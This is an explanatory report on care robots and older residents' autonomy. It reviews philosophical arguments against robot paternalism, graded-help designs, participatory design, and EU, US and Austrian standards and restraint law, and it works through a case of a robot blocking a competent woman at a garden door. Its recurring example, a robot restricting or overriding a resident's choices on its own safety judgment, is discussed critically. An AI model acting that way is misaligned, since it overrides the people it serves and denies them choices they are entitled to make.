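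Liedo gives three reasons. The users are competent adults, so others should presume they can decide about their own well-being. Relatives and health workers can still handle conflicts between a person's health and her wishes, since a robot need not replace them. The most distinctive reason, which Liedo takes from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, is that paternalism requires a certain relationship. A parent may forbid a child more sweets, but a stranger has much less right to. A daughter's relationship with her mother might justify keeping the salt away from her, but a robot has no relationship with the mother that could justify this.

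This argument is more convincing about salt than about emergencies, because a stranger may pull someone out of the path of a car. It also leaves a gap, since Liedo allows a robot to take part in paternalism by humans if their action meets the standards that apply to humans. The robot at the garden door therefore could not block the woman based on its own calculation, but it might be allowed to do so on her daughter's instructions.

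The effect of this rule depends on what counts as supervision. If a nurse oversees twelve robots from a tablet and taps "approve" each time one proposes to close a door, a human has technically made every decision. For the rule to mean anything, the nurse would need to know why the resident wants to go out and have time to talk to her.

The ban is easy to inspect, like any hard constraint that needs no estimate, and it would change existing designs such as the Andersons' medication robot, which automatically tells an overseer when a competent patient refuses medication. Liedo, by contrast, wants users to have a high level of control over what information reaches relatives and health workers.

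Liedo's rule covers only competent users, and in Liedo's view someone who loses competence would no longer be suited to this type of robot. That is consistent, but residents would lose the robot just as they were losing other things, and Schulz's visiting experiment suggests that withdrawing a benefit people have got used to may harm them. The proposal is a philosophical analysis, and Liedo recommends long-term studies of how the robot affects its users.

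### Giving no more help than she needs

A robot that never overrules a resident can still take over by helping too much. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) describes Assist, a software architecture that tries to match its help to what a person needs. It detects words that suggest she wants help and tracks her gaze. A look from the task to the silent robot may mean she wants its attention, and glances back and forth may mean she wants to know whether she has done something right.

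Assist sorts these signs into five levels of need. A planner then works out the remaining steps of the task and turns the first into a hint, at one of four strengths that Wilson borrowed from occupational therapy. The table gives invented examples of the robot's responses as a resident fills her weekly pill box.

| Level of need | What she is doing | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Working steadily | Stay quiet |
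| Hesitation | Pausing over a pill | Wait |
| Confirmation | Glancing from the box to the robot | "That's right." |
| Looking for the answer herself | Turning the packet over | "The label may help." |
| Wanting the answer from the robot | Asking where the pill goes | "That one goes in Tuesday", or pointing |

This approach would suit the residents in the puzzle experiment, who did worse after staff placed the pieces for them. The robot can also explain a suggestion so the resident can tell it where its reasoning went wrong, but it can't yet use that feedback to correct itself.

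Assist protects how a resident does a task better than her decision about whether to do it. The planner is built on the assumption that the pills belong in the box. If she has decided to leave out Tuesday's water tablet because she has a long bus ride, every hint about Tuesday will push her towards a goal she has dropped. She can state preferences, which the planner treats as constraints, but someone has to record that skipping the tablet is a preference and not a mistake. The robot could also misread her eye signals, since she may keep glancing at it simply because it makes her uneasy. Wilson names the lack of a measure of success as a major gap. Without one, a developer can't tell whether a version that speaks less is more respectful or just less useful.

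### What residents change when they help design the robot

All these designs involve choices that residents could make themselves, such as how much of a burden the robot should consider a question to be, or which goals are on its list. In value-sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed in the 1990s, designers identify everyone a product affects, find out which of their values are at stake and build the product accordingly. Participatory design goes further and lets future users help make the design decisions.

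Designers can consult residents and still build a robot that overrides their preferences. Liedo reports Aimee van Wynsberghe's view that designers should weigh users' preferences against values of good care that don't depend on anyone's preferences. A team that followed this view might listen to Marie, note that she wants her water brought to her, and still build a robot that makes her walk to get it. Residents who join a design process should at least know whether their preferences will settle the design or be weighed against other values.

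The clearest case of participation changing a design involves a different group of users, people with visual impairments. Wilson describes how Azenkot, Feng and Cakmak included them among the designers of a robot guide for buildings. When the team considered whether the robot should approach anyone who seemed to need guidance, the designers with visual impairments rejected the idea because they wanted to decide for themselves if and when to get help. Their participation changed the rule for when the robot offers help, which matters far more than its colour or voice.

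Most examples with older people only list requirements. Lee and colleagues concluded from their interviews that residents should be able to pause, cancel or override any action, and that buttons should still work when speech recognition fails. These are good requirements, but nobody has yet built the system they apply to. Ajaykumar and Huang suggest that older people might program robots themselves, but add that researchers still need to find out whether older people would want to.

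Study participants are often healthier than the people who will live with the robots. Ajaykumar and Huang's participants had only mild physical impairments. They were mostly uninterested in reminders or help with dressing for themselves, but thought these could be useful to others, such as people with dementia. A designer could read this as support for giving those people a more controlling robot, though none of them were in the study. Some of the participants may themselves need such help in ten years, and their views may be different by then.

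A manufacturer could show that participation made a difference by publishing what residents asked for, what it changed as a result and what it turned down. The rejected requests would be the most informative, particularly where a resident wanted an off switch and the care home paying for the robot did not. Designers should also ask residents again once they have lived with the robot for a few months. A resident interviewed beforehand can only imagine having a machine ask about her curtains every evening, and she may want it to stop once she has experienced it.

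## What standards and law require

Two sets of rules apply to the robot at the garden door. Product rules set safety requirements for its manufacturer and mainly protect the resident's body. Protection of her choices depends mostly on care rules, which govern how the home may treat residents. These care rules were written for straps, bed rails and locked doors rather than robots.

### Safety standards for care robots

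The main international safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. A second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, but not medical ones. The standard is voluntary, though following it can help a manufacturer show that a robot meets the European Union's legal requirements.

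ISO's 2024 draft of the new edition covers hazards such as batteries, collisions and robots that become unstable while carrying loads. It also has clauses on mental stress and on "autonomous decisions and actions", but its aim is to prevent harm, not to protect a resident's choices. If a robot correctly detects wet paving and gently blocks a doorway without hurting anyone, it has behaved safely even if the resident objects. Another clause covers protection against unauthorised use. A home could provide this with a staff password, which might also prevent the resident from using the robot.

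Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, point out that such robots often fall between medical-device law and the ISO standard. They want regulators to define safety more broadly, to include mental health and effects on society. That definition would cover a robot that frightens residents, but perhaps not one that keeps a calm, healthy woman indoors against her will.

The British standard BS 8611 comes closer to protecting her choice. The 2023 edition, the British Standards Institution's *Robots and robotic devices*, covers ethical hazards, which include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. A designer following it could list "the resident stops asking to go out" as a hazard of the garden robot alongside "the robot runs over her foot". However, BS 8611 gives designers and managers guidance and imposes no requirements. It can protect a resident's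 safety and choice if a home writes it into a purchase contract, but a resident can't complain to an inspector that a robot breaks it.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is binding and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, so it would normally apply to a robot that rolls around a care home, but not to a ceiling lamp that detects falls.

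The regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". Manufacturers have to identify the hazards their machine may create and remove or reduce them. A robot arm that could bruise a resident is a hazard under this definition, but a missed walk is not. The regulation also mentions psychological stress from interacting with a machine, so manufacturers should consider whether a robot could frighten people.

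Most machines must also have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. This would help a resident whose sleeve was caught in the robot's arm, but it wouldn't help her if the robot was blocking the garden door, because the robot would still be in the way after it stopped. She would need a command that makes the robot move aside, and the general requirements on stopping don't include one.

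A requirement that looks more promising is that, where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must tell its "operators" what it is going to do and why. Operators are the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A resident who sends the robot for water is probably an operator. If she only wants to get past it, she may be an "exposed person", someone in the zone where the machine could hurt her. The regulation doesn't require the machine to give exposed persons the same explanation.

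Some of the safety rules could work against a resident. The regulation prohibits operators from changing settings in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. This keeps people from disabling safeguards, but a manufacturer might cite it to justify not letting a resident switch off the door-blocking function. The regulation's list of safety components also includes "restraint systems to keep persons in their seats". That makes sense for a seat belt on a moving machine, but if a home used a similar strap to keep a resident in an armchair, care law could treat it as an unlawful restraint.

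### When a care robot is high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. A care robot can fall into this class in two ways.

The first depends on product safety law. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation requires this for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. A system that keeps learning in the care home clearly fits. It is less clear whether a neural network that its developer trained once and then froze also fits, because the regulation doesn't define the phrase.

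The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for assistance or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone. The provider, usually the manufacturer, determines the intended purpose, so the same software might count as a safety component if it is sold to prevent falls but not if it is sold as company on walks. Two lawyers, Ahmadi and Haas (2026), had already named assistance functions as a borderline case when they wrote about the Commission's draft guidelines before the change became law. Having Wi-Fi doesn't make a robot high-risk, even if an outside body has to test the radio.

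The second way is through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes recognising emotions, which the Act defines as inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. A companion robot that judges from a resident's face whether she is sad would normally be covered. A robot that infers from her gait or gaze that she intends to go to the garden might also be covered, but that reading is untested.

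The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

| Care robot | Position under EU law | When the oversight requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Infers emotions from faces or voices | High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device whose AI needs an outside assessment | High-risk because of product law | 2 August 2028 |
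| Machine with a self-evolving safety system | High-risk, but mainly under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028, through rules the Commission has yet to adopt |
| Only chats and gives reminders | Usually not high-risk | Never |

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk robot model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

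The third row of the table also has an odd consequence for the AI Act's ban on systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and would cover some manipulative care robots. But the Omnibus lists the only articles of the Act that apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and the ban is not among them. On a literal reading, a talking pill dispenser would have to obey the ban, while a robot with a high-risk safety system would not. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted this, and a court might refuse to read the text this way.

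### Who oversees the robot

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those rights include liberty, so oversight is meant to protect a resident's choices as well as her health and safety.

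However, the overseer doesn't have to be the resident. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system, here the care home) appoints the overseers, who must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The home could appoint a resident, but it will nearly always choose a nurse or a manager, who may have asked for the door-blocking.

If a resident buys a robot for her own home, nobody has to appoint an overseer, because the Act doesn't treat people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. She may be able to control the robot herself if the manufacturer has given her the controls.

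For robots that are machinery, even the duty to appoint someone to oversee them may disappear. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of requirements that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. The list includes Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission could therefore require manufacturers to build robots that someone can oversee without requiring care homes to have anyone oversee them. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that how well the new arrangement works will depend on what the Commission writes.

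### Restraint in American nursing homes

US federal rules protect a resident's choices more directly. They apply to nursing homes in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, but not to assisted-living facilities or private homes. Residents may choose their activities and daily schedules, refuse treatment, and exercise their rights without interference or coercion from the nursing home.

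They also have a right to be free from physical restraints that a home imposes for discipline or convenience and that they don't need for a medical symptom. If a restraint is justified, the home must use the least restrictive one for the shortest time and keep documenting whether the resident still needs it. In its guidance to inspectors, CMS defines a physical restraint as a method or device that meets three conditions:

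- it is attached or adjacent to the resident's body;
- the resident cannot easily remove it;
- it restricts her freedom of movement or her access to her own body.

CMS adds that falls are not a medical symptom that warrants physical restraint. This matters for care robots because preventing falls is the most likely reason for one to hold a resident back.

The guidance also covers position-change alarms, such as bed and chair alarms. CMS warns that such an alarm may have the effect of a physical restraint if a resident stays still for fear of setting it off. The same reasoning could apply to a robot that calls out "please sit down" whenever a resident stands up, though CMS doesn't mention robots. The reasoning would apply less well to a door alarm, because the guidance doesn't count alarms that monitor unsafe wandering as position-change alarms.

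These rules protect residents' physical safety and their right to make choices. State and federal inspectors enforce them, and nursing homes that break them can be fined. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held in *Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski* that residents of publicly owned nursing homes can sue under federal civil rights law over unnecessary restraints. Residents of privately owned homes generally have to rely on inspectors and state law.

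### Restriction of liberty in Austria

Austria has a comparable law, the Heimaufenthaltsgesetz, or Nursing Home Residence Act, in force since 2005. It applies when someone, against or without a resident's will, uses or threatens to use physical means to prevent her from changing her location. The Act expressly includes electronic measures. Unlike the American definition, it doesn't require anything to be next to her body.

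A home may restrict a resident only if she has a mental illness or intellectual disability and, because of it, seriously endangers herself or others. The restriction must be indispensable, suitable and proportionate, and it is not allowed if a gentler measure would be enough. An authorised person, such as a doctor or qualified nurse, must order it. The home must record the restriction's reason, type, start and duration, and notify an independent residents' representative, who can ask a court to review it.

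### A robot in the doorway

Suppose the woman who wants to walk to the garden has the capacity to make that decision. The care home's robot rolls into the doorway and stays there when she asks it to move, but never touches her. After five minutes, she goes back to her chair.

In Austria, the Nursing Home Residence Act applies. The robot physically prevented the resident from going where she wanted, without her consent. Nothing suggests that a mental illness or disability puts her in serious danger, so the home had no ground for restricting her, however wet the path was. A nurse's order wouldn't have made the restriction lawful. The home's best argument is probably that another door was open and the robot only forced her to take a detour.

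The result under the restraint rule is less certain in an American nursing home. The robot restricted her movement, and she couldn't easily remove it. But it was already standing in the doorway when she walked up to it, so an inspector would have to decide whether it was "adjacent" to her body. Even if it wasn't, the home interfered with her right to choose her own activities, which is hard to defend because she has capacity.

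In both countries, the care home is the first to be held responsible for the override, because the care rules place duties on the home and its staff. The home can't avoid those duties by saying that a machine made the decision. A malfunction, such as a faulty map, is a harder case, because nobody would have decided to restrict the resident. No court or regulator appears to have published a decision on either version of the case.

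The manufacturer is in a stronger position. If the robot worked as described and hurt nobody, it may well comply with the Machinery Regulation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It requires compensation for injuries from defective products, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for a lost afternoon in the garden. If the woman had fallen while trying to squeeze past the robot, she could have a claim against the manufacturer, and a court could order the company to disclose evidence.

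The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) asked who is responsible for a robot's actions and errors, but did not address civil and criminal liability because no widely accepted arguments had emerged. The new directive settles part of the civil liability question, mainly for injuries. It remains untested whether a nurse who switched on the blocking function in January could be personally liable for what the robot did in June.

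To prove what happened, the woman would need evidence that she wanted to leave, that the robot stopped her, and that the home had set it up to do so or allowed it to. She shouldn't have to prove her capacity where the law presumes it, as England's Mental Capacity Act does. The evidence is probably spread across several records.

| Record | What it could prove | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the robot's safety decisions | When it entered the doorway and which rule it followed | The EU requires it only for some robots and for one year |
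| Log of software versions and interventions | Which safety software was running, and whether anyone had intervened | It may not include ordinary changes to the home's settings |
| Care record | Her capacity, her wishes and the reason for any restriction | The home writes it |
| Recording of the conversation | That she asked the robot to move | It intrudes on her privacy, and the safety rules don't require it |

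Under the Machinery Regulation, the first two logs exist only so that manufacturers can show authorities that a machine complies. The woman could ask for her personal data under EU data protection law, but whether a manufacturer could refuse because of this limit on the logs' purpose is untested. The first log might also omit the incident. It has to cover decisions by systems that ensure a safety function, and a manufacturer could argue that a safety function means protecting people from the robot, not from wet paving.

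A care home that wanted to be accountable would have the robot record each time it refused to move. A few lines of text, without video, would be enough to give the time, the resident's request, the rule that applied and who had switched that rule on. The resident should be able to read the entry and add her own account.
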